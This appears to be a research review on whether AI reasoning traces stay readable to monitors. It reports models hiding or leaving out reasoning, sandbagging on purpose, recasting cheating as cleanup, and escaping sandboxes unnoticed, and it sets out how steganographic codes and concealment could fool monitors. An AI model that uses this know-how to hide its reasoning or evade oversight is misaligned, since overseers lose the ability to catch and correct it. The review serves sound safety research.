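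A student that copied these examples perfectly would cheat in about 2% of attempts, down from 10%, but it would never mention the cheating. The share of attempts flagged by the monitor would fall from 8% to zero, which overstates the improvement. The developer could avoid some of this by checking the submitted work for cheating as well as the trace.

There is little direct evidence on whether student models pick up this habit. The closest evidence is Wang, Pachocki and colleagues' finding that training on model-generated data can increase controllability, which would include the ability to leave out a topic when asked.

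But a model that can omit something on request may not do so unprompted. The study calls controllability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, and Inc. Russia reports that in some of its tests the more controllable models were no better at evading monitors. The result is therefore a reason to check what goes into model-generated training data, but only weak evidence that a student model inherits concealment from its teacher.

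### Anthropic's test with paraphrased traces

The best evidence on inherited codes comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, which investigated whether an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hiding information in the wording of its traces. For example, a model could store one bit by choosing between a bulleted and a numbered list, then use that bit several steps later.

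The researchers took 10,000 of the model's traces that led to correct answers on mathematics problems and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They then fine-tuned the base model, the version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from before reasoning training, on the paraphrases. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on the original traces.

Suppose the original traces did contain a code. Paraphrasing would keep the visible argument but scramble the hidden information. Later steps that depended on that information would no longer follow from the text, so a student trained on the paraphrases would have to guess them. That student should end up less accurate than the one trained on the originals, which still contained all the information the teacher had used.

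The two students had almost the same accuracy on the MATH benchmark. Students trained to write no trace, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly. So the reasoning helped, and not only by giving the students extra tokens to compute with. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the meaning of the text, which a reader could also understand.

Fine-tuning was important to the design. The researchers also tried paraphrasing each part of a trace while the model was still writing it, but the interruptions seemed to disrupt its reasoning. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, without paraphrasing, lowered accuracy by 7%. Fine-tuning gives a student a chance to adapt to the new format.

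Even a loss of accuracy would not have proved there was a code. When the researchers paraphrased traces in separate chunks, the students did worse, particularly the smaller ones. The chunked paraphrases had a less consistent style, which may have made them harder to imitate. The researchers also kept chunked paraphrases whose length had changed by more than a quarter, whereas they had removed such paraphrases in the main experiment.

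A small loss from paraphrasing doesn't rule out a code either, since the paraphrase may preserve part of it. If paraphrasing destroyed only a fifth of the hidden information, a loss of 1.4 percentage points could mean that the code contributed about 7 points. That would still be small compared with the benefit of having a trace at all, but a loss of 5 points could mean that the code contributed 25. Anthropic also notes that a code might help a model discover good methods during reinforcement learning, even if a student could later learn those methods from plain text.

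The result covers one early version of one model on mathematics, where the model had no obvious reason to hide anything. It is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning had not made that model depend on encoded reasoning.

The published examples also show a student picking up the paraphraser's style. The paraphraser often turned the original model's doubts into the blunt phrase "This is wrong", and the student used the phrase too. In one example, the student correctly gave the cosine and sine of 330°, wrote "This is wrong", and then incorrectly argued that the cosine should be negative. A paraphraser can therefore introduce a misleading habit while removing any hidden code.

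### Traits hidden in strings of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data that doesn't mention it. They called this subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any response that contains anything besides numbers. A student fine-tuned on the remaining responses becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

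Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. One likely reason is that the link between numbers and cats is an accident of a particular model's weights. Making certain digits more likely also makes "cat" slightly more likely in that model and in a student with the same weights, but a different model links those digits to something else or to nothing in particular.

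A company runs a greater risk of passing on hidden traits when it trains a model on traces from a sibling with the same base than when it trains on a rival's traces. Starting from a new pretraining run should reduce this risk, but checking the text for readability would not, because the numbers that carry the traits look normal.

A student model doesn't have to be related to its teacher to learn a written code. If the teacher always writes S for heads, the pattern is in the text, and the student can learn it from enough examples. Subliminal learning also isn't encoded reasoning, because the teacher doesn't use the numbers to work anything out. It shows only that filtering the visible content of a dataset doesn't remove everything a related model could learn from it.

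The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in small open-weight models, with 10,000 number sequences in each dataset. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W₀ and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

Here B and A are the new matrices, α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits how complex the change can be. Before training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its responses to the test questions. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of responses at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

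How often the trait appeared also depended on the system prompt. Students trained with a prompt calling them ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of responses when tested with the same prompt, but in about 1% when tested with Qwen's usual prompt. A developer who tests with a different prompt from the one used in training could easily miss the trait.

Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Their conclusion is reassuring for cases where developers train all of a model's weights, but less so for OpenAI's models. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect when fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which fine-tuning method it uses.

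### Few tests with genuinely unreadable traces

Very few experiments test the central worry directly. The obvious test would be to train a new model on traces that had become unreadable during reinforcement learning, then check whether it could use the strange text to solve problems. The SPAR researchers proposed a similar test for gibberish, but their post doesn't report a result.

Researchers have instead designed codes and taught them to models. Liu and colleagues' codebook and the invented tokens in *Thinking Without Words* show that a model can learn a working code when trained to use it. They don't show that reinforcement learning would produce a code as regular and easy to learn.

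Anthropic's researchers also tried a crude form of compression, randomly removing words from traces and fine-tuning a weaker base model on what was left. Removing 5% of the words lowered performance slightly, and removing 20% lowered it much more. Student models apparently have trouble imitating badly damaged text, which could limit how far unreadable reasoning spreads. But a model that had learned to compress its traces would presumably keep the important words, whereas random deletion removes them as often as any others.

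OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One copy learned from the teacher's exact traces, and the other from what an ordinary user would see, including summaries of the traces. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on traces usually did better. After further training, it did better only at the highest amount of computing power tested, and the copy trained on summaries did better at lower amounts.

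This could mean that the exact traces contain useful steps that the summaries leave out, or that the exact wording helps, as it would if the traces contained a code. A third student trained on full-length paraphrases would help separate the two explanations. The summaries may also have taught the second student to reason more tersely, which would explain its advantage when computing power was limited. If so, companies that train on a rival's summaries could end up with models that write sparser traces than the rival's models do.

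### A bad start or a good one

Redwood thinks inheritance could plausibly matter more for monitorability than OpenAI's accidental grading of traces did. One reader of its review thought that even if the teacher was easy to monitor, a student fine-tuned on its traces might learn that a trace should look nice, and then avoid reasoning openly about bad behaviour later. But the reader noted that a model trained without example traces might carry over the habits of its ordinary answers, which are no more candid. The reader guessed that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning makes little difference either way, unless it causes broader misbehaviour.

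Early fine-tuning on clean traces may also help reasoning stay readable. The forecasting experiments described earlier support this, since starting from example traces kept models coherent under a method that otherwise made their reasoning break down. Sullivan and Koller's theorem about supervised fine-tuning also supports it by limiting drift from the examples, but such a limit helps only if the examples are readable.

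Developers often use the fine-tuned model as the reference for the KL penalty, so the penalty can preserve what the model learned from its teacher, whether that was coded or clean reasoning. In the earlier example, the code was a million times less likely than English and needed 13.8β of extra reward to become equally likely. Fine-tuning on coded traces might make the code only ten times less likely, which would lower the extra reward needed to β · ln(10), or 2.3β. Clean examples that make the code a billion times less likely would raise it to 20.7β.

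Training on an earlier model's traces seems most dangerous when the developer assumes they are clean without checking. It can help when someone has checked that the traces are readable and candid. Candour is harder to check than readability, because a reader can't see what the earlier model left out.

### Hiding traces from copyists

Developers increasingly hide exact traces so that competitors can't train on them. The Frontier Model Forum considers copying reasoning traces one of the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows its customers summaries, while some of Anthropic's models, including Fable and Mythos, show no trace by default.

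OpenAI also sends customers an encrypted copy of the trace, which their software returns with the next request so the model can continue from it. In a July 2026 campaign, users tried to get OpenAI's models to write out this hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 attempts from more than 4,000 users.

Summaries and encryption put no training pressure on the trace, because they act only after the model has written it. They can even reduce such pressure. Showing users raw traces gives a company a reason to train the traces to be polite, since they may contain material that breaks its rules for what users should see. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommended using a separate model to summarise or clean up the trace for users, so that developers could leave the original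 alone.

Training a model to resist extraction is riskier. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) lists model training among the company's defences. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that, across all the defences, the average success rate of attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

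If a grader penalises answers that repeat the trace, the model can avoid the penalty by refusing to repeat it, or by writing a trace that is hard to restate or contains less worth stealing. Refusing is much easier to learn, and once the model refuses reliably, the penalty no longer depends on how the trace is written. The pressure to change the trace is therefore probably small, but a developer could check by comparing traces from before and after this training.

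A more direct defence would be to make the traces useless to a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes doing this by changing how the model picks its tokens, without retraining it. A developer who instead rewarded the model for traces that students couldn't learn from would create a strong incentive for encoded reasoning, since the ideal trace would make sense only to the model that wrote it. The developer's own monitors would have trouble reading it too, whereas encryption protects the trace without making it harder for them to read.

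Hiding traces also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when the traces become unreadable. Researchers needed R1's public traces to check whether its strange text came from its host. If they had seen only summaries, the text would have been fluent with either host.

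## Whether models are able to hide reasoning, and whether stronger ones need to

A penalty or a misconfigured grader can reward a model for hiding its reasoning, but the model still has to be able to hide it. It could reason in a code, keep incriminating material out of its trace, or solve the problem without writing anything down. Models in 2026 still seem to be bad at reasoning in a disguised code, but they have become much better at the other two, and either ability might leave them with little need for a code.

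### Hiding a message and hiding the work

In steganographic reasoning, a model works something out inside text about another subject. Nobody has yet observed this in a production model. Schulz and colleagues give three possible reasons: current training may rarely reward it, models may have too little control over their reasoning traces, or the skill may be hard to learn. To find out how hard the skill is, they turned off the trace and had models hide a computation in an ordinary answer, because models control their answers much better than their traces.

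The hidden computation was simple. In one version, the model kept a running total. In another, it tracked a ball hidden under one of five cups as the cups were rearranged. A transformer can compute the running total in parallel, so a correct total doesn't prove that the model used its hidden notes. The cup game probably lies outside TC⁰, so a long enough game should force the model to write down where the ball is.

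The researchers compared steganographic reasoning with the two simpler skills it combines. In messaging, the prompt supplied the values and the model only had to hide them in its answer. In encoded reasoning, the model had to work out the values and record them in an unusual format, with no innocent text around them. A separate model rated how suspicious each answer looked.

Eight frontier models first tried this from a description and a few worked examples. Several could hide a message accurately without looking suspicious. When they had to work out the values themselves, their answers were either accurate or inconspicuous, but almost never both. They typically got the first few values right and guessed the rest. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first values silently, then wrote them in without reading them back. In the cup game, no model was more accurate with steganographic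 reasoning than with no written steps.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A 35-billion-parameter model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about 100 steps. After 760 steps of training on steganographic reasoning, it got 69% of the hidden values right. There were five values, each with two possibilities, so a model that got the first two right and guessed the rest would average 70%.

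The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, in case the model had just never stumbled on the behaviour. The table gives the number of training steps that each model needed to get 95% of the values right:

| Model | Running total, messaging | Running total, steganographic reasoning | Cup game, messaging | Cup game, steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
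| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 training steps. Models learned steganographic reasoning in six of eleven cases, and it took them 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Two of the five failures are weak evidence that the model couldn't learn it, because the researchers stopped training Inkling, and Qwen on the cup game, after only twice as many steps as messaging had needed, and every success took at least 2.4 times as many.

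### Too much for one forward pass

Models easily learn messaging and encoded reasoning separately but struggle to combine them into steganographic reasoning. Schulz and colleagues suggest this is because so much has to happen in one forward pass, the single trip through the layers that produces a token. For messaging, the model has to encode a value while writing sensible text. For encoded reasoning, it has to read its previous value, compute the next one and encode that. Steganographic reasoning requires all of this in the same pass. They offer this as a hypothesis, since they didn't design the experiments to test it.

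The one task where models succeeded, a packing problem, fits the hypothesis. In it, the model tries several ways of choosing items before settling on the best. The answer is repetitive and full of choices that are supposed to be arbitrary, so the model could hide values in those choices without having to do any other work there. With examples in its prompt, GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to keep an accurate hidden record for 24 steps. It got the final result right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. The 35-billion-parameter model learned the task in about 20 steps of reinforcement learning.

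The most worrying finding came when the researchers rewarded only the final hidden result on this task. The 35-billion-parameter model never did better than chance. A 397-billion-parameter model reached 100% by step 30 and began keeping the hidden record, although they did not reward the record itself. The prompt had described the code, so the model only had to discover that using it helped. Even so, rewarding outcomes alone led the larger model, but not the smaller one, to reason steganographically.

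The successful models seem to have used the values they hid. When Schulz and colleagues changed one hidden value, no model recovered the correct sequence beyond the first three or four positions. Most carried the error forward, and the rest produced values that matched neither sequence. The researchers call this good but not conclusive evidence, because the change also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation.

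The researchers meant their results to be an upper limit on what models can do, because the models had explicit instructions, the hidden tasks were far simpler than planning serious misbehaviour, and most of the training rewarded each hidden value separately. But the limit could be too low. Another code might be much easier to learn, although letting the models design their own didn't help. The researchers also couldn't afford to use reinforcement learning on frontier models, so those models could learn only from the examples in their prompts. In each setting where only some models succeeded on the packing task, the successful ones included a more capable model.

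The findings are therefore more reassuring about the models tested than about their successors. Schulz and colleagues also warn that AI agents make many arbitrary choices in their work, such as how to name variables in code, and recommend that monitors pay special attention to these choices.

### Secret mathematics in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran a harder test on its own models before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the test, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to complete a software task while secretly solving a mathematics problem. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it could not solve them without writing out its reasoning.

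Neither Astra nor its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could solve the problems without a monitor noticing. Sol almost completely failed some problems that it could usually solve when it didn't have to avoid detection. Astra solved those problems, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't do complex reasoning steganographically.

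This is good evidence about what Astra could do when simply asked, but weaker evidence about what training could teach it, because OpenAI didn't train Astra to hide this work. The monitor also had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics. A monitor in ordinary use wouldn't have a specific subject to look for, so it might miss some attempts that this one caught.

Astra's ordinary traces have become somewhat harder to read. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model before release, found that it reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.5 or Sol. People can generally follow it, but more of its phrases have no clear meaning, and AISI expects that extra context would explain only some of them. AISI also found preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less readable later in tasks with several turns. The unclear phrases are the most likely place to find encoded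 reasoning in Astra, but AISI did not report whether the model's answers depend on them.

### Following instructions about the trace

A model doesn't need to encode incriminating reasoning if it can leave it out of its trace. OpenAI uses CoT-Control to measure controllability, meaning how well a model can control what its trace contains. The test gives a model a problem and an instruction about its trace, such as to avoid a certain word or use only lowercase letters, and counts how many traces follow the instruction.

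OpenAI's top score of 15.4% in March 2026 covered only current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and less than 10% for most of the others. The same models followed comparable instructions about their final answers 38 to 69% of the time, so unclear instructions don't explain the lower scores for reasoning. After using the forbidden word "XOR", GPT-5.2 wrote "Oops" and then used the word four more times.

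Models scored only slightly higher, by up to four percentage points, when they were told they were being monitored. OpenAI used an automated search to find prompts that increased control, but the gains mostly disappeared on new kinds of instruction. Controllability fell more than tenfold in a 7-billion-parameter model as it was trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. OpenAI said it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

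Newer models soon followed the instruction more often. On traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed it 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Astra improved on all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction. In a separate test by AISI, Astra followed the instruction on 93% of samples, up from 48% for Sol.

These figures come from short traces. A rough calculation shows why length matters so much. If a model breaks the instruction at a constant rate r per token, the chance that a trace of n tokens contains no mistake is

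P = e^(−rn)

For traces of about 1,000 tokens, Astra's score implies one mistake every 2,000 tokens, compared with one every 550 for Sol and one every 250 for GPT-5.5. At Astra's rate, about 0.7% of 10,000-token traces would be free of mistakes. These estimates assume that mistakes are independent, which they aren't in practice, and OpenAI says Astra can sometimes follow a complex instruction throughout a very long trace. But AISI found that Astra's control drops sharply as the reasoning gets longer.

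OpenAI compared traces of equal length, which probably understates the practical change, because Astra tends to write less than Sol and so has fewer chances to make a mistake.

### What made Astra better at it

Control increased in Astra during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what OpenAI had reported in March. Tomek Korbak, then an OpenAI researcher, announced this after the model's release and said that earlier OpenAI models had not shown the same increase. Later findings by Wang, Pachocki and colleagues on reinforcement learning agree with this.

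The March result and Astra's may be compatible because the models were trained differently. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained only on mathematics and had no earlier fine-tuning, so little in its training would have kept it following instructions while it reasoned. A frontier model is trained on many kinds of task, and plenty of them reward it for doing exactly what someone asked. Jakub Pachocki's point about models mixing their reasoning with supervised messages could also help explain the change. If a model comes to treat its trace more like its other writing, it may begin to follow instructions there just as well.

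Korbak also reported that control was strongly correlated with silent reasoning across several generations of models. A plausible reason is that a model that already knows the answer can write whatever the user wants in its trace, while a model that has to work out the problem there has little room for anything else. In an example from OpenAI, Astra had to identify a historical official while thinking about something else. It described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Nothing suggests that this description helped Astra find the answer, although the trace looks a little like steganography.

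The correlation is not strong evidence by itself, since almost everything about these models improved from one generation to the next. A better test would measure control only on problems that a model can't solve silently. If silent reasoning explains the increase, control should remain poor on those problems. The decline on longer traces fits this explanation, but it would also happen if every extra token were another chance to make a mistake.

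A developer could also teach this skill by accident. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, fine-tuned models to follow instructions about their traces and found that controllability rose by 5.9% on average in a different test. The gain was still 5.0% after leaving out an instruction that appeared in both tests. So a modest amount of such data could have a general effect, although Astra's improvement over Sol was much larger.

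Direct pressure on the traces is another possible cause, since laboratories have often applied it by mistake. Korbak said OpenAI did not think this caused Astra's lower monitorability, and attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence. That explanation would be the least convenient, because a developer can correct a faulty grader but will not want to give up a more capable model.

### When control becomes concealment

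Following an instruction to write in capitals is very different from hiding a plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes it as an open question whether models with more control are harder to monitor. It cites a finding that controllability predicted which models would obscure their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. The ability to begin sentences in a required way was predictive, but the ability to change the case of letters was not. An average over all kinds of instruction may therefore be a poor predictor of concealment.

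OpenAI's tests of Astra are more direct and show that it can conceal some things when told to. In one test, the company asked its models to deliberately do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both Astra and Sol. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor reading only the trace caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. On a programming benchmark, it caught none of Astra's.

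Astra also became less open without being told to hide anything. OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy system and, in some runs, mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning. Mentioning the monitor made Astra write much shorter traces, and some successful attacks had no trace at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

In all of these results, Astra hid its reasoning by leaving it out. It can choose a wrong answer without writing out a plan, and evidently it could sometimes carry out the attack without one too. The tests also used explicit instructions to misbehave, so they measure what Astra can do, not how often it would do so by choice. In the deliberate-failure test, just mentioning the monitor made no difference.

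OpenAI told Astra to be either more or less monitorable on programming tasks that it could complete only by cheating. Astra could make its cheating harder to detect, but not easier. A model could therefore mislead its developers by lowering its monitorability score, but apparently not by raising it to make monitoring look more reliable than it is.

### Better prediction, less writing

Silent reasoning doesn't require a model to control its trace at all. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that it improves as the base model gets better at predicting text. They measured this with perplexity:

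perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens in a text and p is the probability the model gave to each one before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to minimize perplexity because a lower value usually means a more capable model.

Pretraining plausibly teaches silent reasoning, because people leave out steps when they write. A textbook may state that 14 × 6 − 9 = 75 without showing any working, and a model predicting that sentence has to produce the 75 in one forward pass. Doing this better lowers the model's perplexity, so pretraining rewards internal reasoning billions of times before any grader sees a trace.

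draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence from several sources and also found a strong correlation. The post asks every frontier developer to publish the relationship for its own models. Lower perplexity tends to come with more parameters, more data and more layers, so the correlation doesn't tell us which of these helps most. That matters little for forecasting, because developers will keep pursuing all of them.

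The later study lists certain architectural changes among the things that improve silent reasoning. Korbak had said earlier that OpenAI didn't think architecture caused Astra's decline in monitorability. Both could be true if the changes made only a small difference in Astra.

AISI measures a model's silent reasoning by how long a strong student would need to solve a competition mathematics problem that the model solves half the time without a written reasoning trace. Before Astra's release, AISI estimated 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a wider study that AISI published in December, concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the estimate for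 Astra was about 40 minutes by then, and no model that AISI had tested before Astra got past about 6.

AISI warned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the result. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and reached a similar figure, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. The same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Astra did particularly well on tasks that need several steps in sequence, such as looking up one item to find out which to look up next. A transformer should benefit most from writing out its steps on tasks like these.

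### Shorter traces and missing evidence

Better silent reasoning makes a model harder to monitor even if the model isn't hiding anything. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, with no instruction to deceive, Astra's traces gave a monitor less evidence than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the difference came from Astra writing shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence, and sometimes writing almost nothing.

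When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, most of the gap disappeared in three of its test environments, but the gap remained in two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but the trace contained what looked like an independent medical reason. Length can't explain this omission, which closely resembles those that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found in much smaller models after training them with length penalties.

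Astra's wording on programming tasks also differed slightly from Sol's. It tended to describe cheating as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol's was more open about getting around a constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment. A person can still read Astra's description, but it doesn't convey the purpose.

### Whether silence makes a code unnecessary

In the earlier example of a complicated hack, a coded plan beat honest work by 30 percentage points, 90% to 60%, and the hack rarely succeeded without a written plan. Suppose a stronger model can carry out the same hack 80% of the time without writing a plan. A coded plan would then add only 10 points, and the model would have to learn far less to leave the plan out than to encode it.

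When a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, training puts little pressure on it to develop a code. The model's reasoning is still hidden, and may be harder to monitor than if it were encoded. A monitor could notice that coded text looked strange, and researchers could try to decipher it, but if the model never writes down its plan, they have no text to examine.

A code would still help with tasks the model can't do silently, provided the model could learn to use it. If, as Schulz and colleagues propose, models fail at steganographic reasoning because too much has to happen in one forward pass, then a model that can do more in each pass should find it easier. Such a model would have less need for a code on short tasks but would be better able to use one on long tasks.

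Researchers could check this by repeating the tests on models with increasing silent ability. If the hypothesis is right, models with more silent ability should need less extra training to reason steganographically. Astra would be an obvious candidate. It failed to hide mathematics from OpenAI's monitor, but it hadn't been given the thousands of worked examples that some of the much weaker models needed.

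### Why long tasks may still need writing

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how much reasoning it can do silently. Suppose a plan has 400 dependent steps. A model that can do 4 of them in each forward pass has to write about 100 intermediate results, and one that can do 40 still has to write about 10. Better silent reasoning makes the trace sparser, but on this account it can't remove the trace from a long enough task unless developers change the architecture. Pachocki said that OpenAI's frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, which suggests that this limit had not moved far by September 2026.

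We can't tell from the estimates in minutes how close models are to the limit. A problem may take a student 40 minutes because it needs one clever idea, after which the solution is short. Planning a long attack on a computer system may involve few clever ideas but many steps, each depending on the result of the last.

OpenAI argues from this that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to misbehaviour that needs no trace. That seems too optimistic, because a harmful task can require a long trace without requiring the incriminating part to be in it. An agent sabotaging a large software project might need thousands of words to understand the code, all of which could honestly describe how the code works. It would only have to choose what to break without writing that reasoning down, and the choice might take less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem. The agent would need encoded reasoning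 only if the incriminating part were too long to work out without writing it down.

Long tasks also leave evidence in a model's actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability by whether monitors can catch a system, which covers its actions as well as its reasoning. In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape from a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网 notes that the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated sequence of actions.

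That experiment suggests that long, complicated misbehaviour is still hard to conceal, though it doesn't show that the model hid its thoughts, because the monitor couldn't see any reasoning. A model using a code would have to overcome the same difficulty. A code is most useful when a model has a lot of reasoning to hide, but AISI found that even recent models struggle to keep specified content out of traces that run to tens of thousands of words.

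## Training choices that keep traces readable, and what they cost

If models still have to write out their reasoning on long tasks, developers have reason to keep those traces readable, but they disagree about how. Those who expect the habits learned in pretraining to last would mostly leave the trace alone, while those who expect them to fade will want training that reinforces them. But rewarding good traces also puts training pressure on the trace, which could itself lead the model to hide its reasoning. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT*, a review of how developers train open-weight models, calls today's mostly readable traces a "happy accident" that developers need to work to keep.

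### Plain language and harmless content

Rewarding readability is process supervision, because the reward depends on the trace's text. In the framework of *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, such a reward is dangerous when it conflicts with the task reward. A reward for plain language usually doesn't, because a model can describe a hack in clear English, but a reward for harmless content does whenever hacking raises the task reward.

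Developers could cross this line by accident. A language model that judges clarity might give a trace a low score because it contains an alarming plan, such as a hack, and the model in training would learn to keep such plans out of its traces. Schulz expects rewards for legibility to work against linguistic drift and alien reasoning but increase the pressure towards steganography. These rewards might also limit a model's abilities by confining it to reasoning that the judge can follow.

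A model can also satisfy either reward by writing a tidy trace that it doesn't use to reach its answer. Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right when it reasons in a messy trace that scores 0.5 for readability, and 80% right when it reasons silently and writes a tidy trace that scores 1. If readability has weight w, the average reward is 0.9 + 0.5w for the messy trace and 0.8 + w for the tidy one, so training favours the tidy trace when w is above 0.2. If the model's silent accuracy rises to 88%, that threshold drops to 0.04. A reward for readability is therefore more likely to produce unused traces as models get better at silent reasoning.

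### Leaving the trace ungraded

The simplest option is to hide traces from graders. The rationale, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, is that reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model that its trace is private and that nobody will punish it for what it thinks there.

Hiding the trace from graders works only if developers check every grader, as the accidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show. Developers also give up a useful training signal, since Baker and colleagues found that a little training against a monitor improved their agents. Hiding the trace doesn't address drift, length penalties or spillover from the answer.

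Developers may be able to reduce spillover separately. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* introduces two mitigations, one for habits that carry over from answers to traces and one for the credit that traces receive for safe-looking answers. Its abstract reports better monitorability without a loss in task performance, though the accompanying post, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, reports this for two of the three settings tested.

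### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language

To stop R1 from mixing languages as R1-Zero had, DeepSeek added the share of words in each trace that were in the target language to the reward for a correct answer. If one word in ten is in the wrong language, the trace loses 0.1, so mixing languages that much increases the expected reward only if it raises the success rate by more than ten percentage points. DeepSeek reported that this slightly reduced performance, a trade-off similar to the one in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*.

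This reward is fairly safe because it is crude. A trace scores the same whether it describes honest work or a hack, so the model gains nothing by hiding the hack. But "Herons dive. Geese eat." gets full marks for English even if the first letters of its words encode the working for the pen problem. The reward prevents one visible kind of drift, and DeepSeek's result doesn't show that it helps monitors catch more misbehaviour.

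### One model to reason and another to answer

Using one model to reason and another to answer reduces the spillover that comes from shared weights, although the small test described earlier gave mixed results. It might also make a code harder to develop, because both models would have to learn it. Schulz suggests that two models would naturally settle on ordinary language.

Two models trained together could still develop a code, as the agents in older communication games drifted from English. Freezing the model that reads the trace and answers would make this much harder, because that model couldn't learn a new code, and the model writing the trace would gain nothing by gradually developing one. The writer could still use French or any other code the reader already knows, and it could still leave things out.

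The extra models take more computing power, and a frozen model limits how much the whole system can improve. Schulz describes several variations. In one, proposed by Biddulph, the trained model starts the reasoning and a frozen model takes over at a random point. Training then adjusts only the last step before the handover, so the trained model learns to write steps that the frozen one can use. Another variation splits a task among separate copies of a model, each seeing only its own part, so a hidden message would have to be passed along with exactly the right part. When Schulz wrote in 2025, nobody had implemented Biddulph's method, and it was unclear whether splitting tasks would work for general problem solving.

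### Paraphrasing during training

During training, a separate model can also paraphrase the trace before the trained model continues from it. As in the paraphrase tests, this should break a code that depends on particular words, so a model that relies on one should do worse at the task. It should also do worse if its trace has drifted so far that the paraphraser can't understand it. The task reward should therefore discourage both, without anyone having to decide which thoughts to penalise.

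Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, trained models to use encoded reasoning and then tested paraphrasing as a defence. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even their best codes to 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a 10,000-token trace (at roughly four characters per token) could carry about 120 bits, or 15 characters. This is enough to pass on a simple decision but far too little to work out a long plan.

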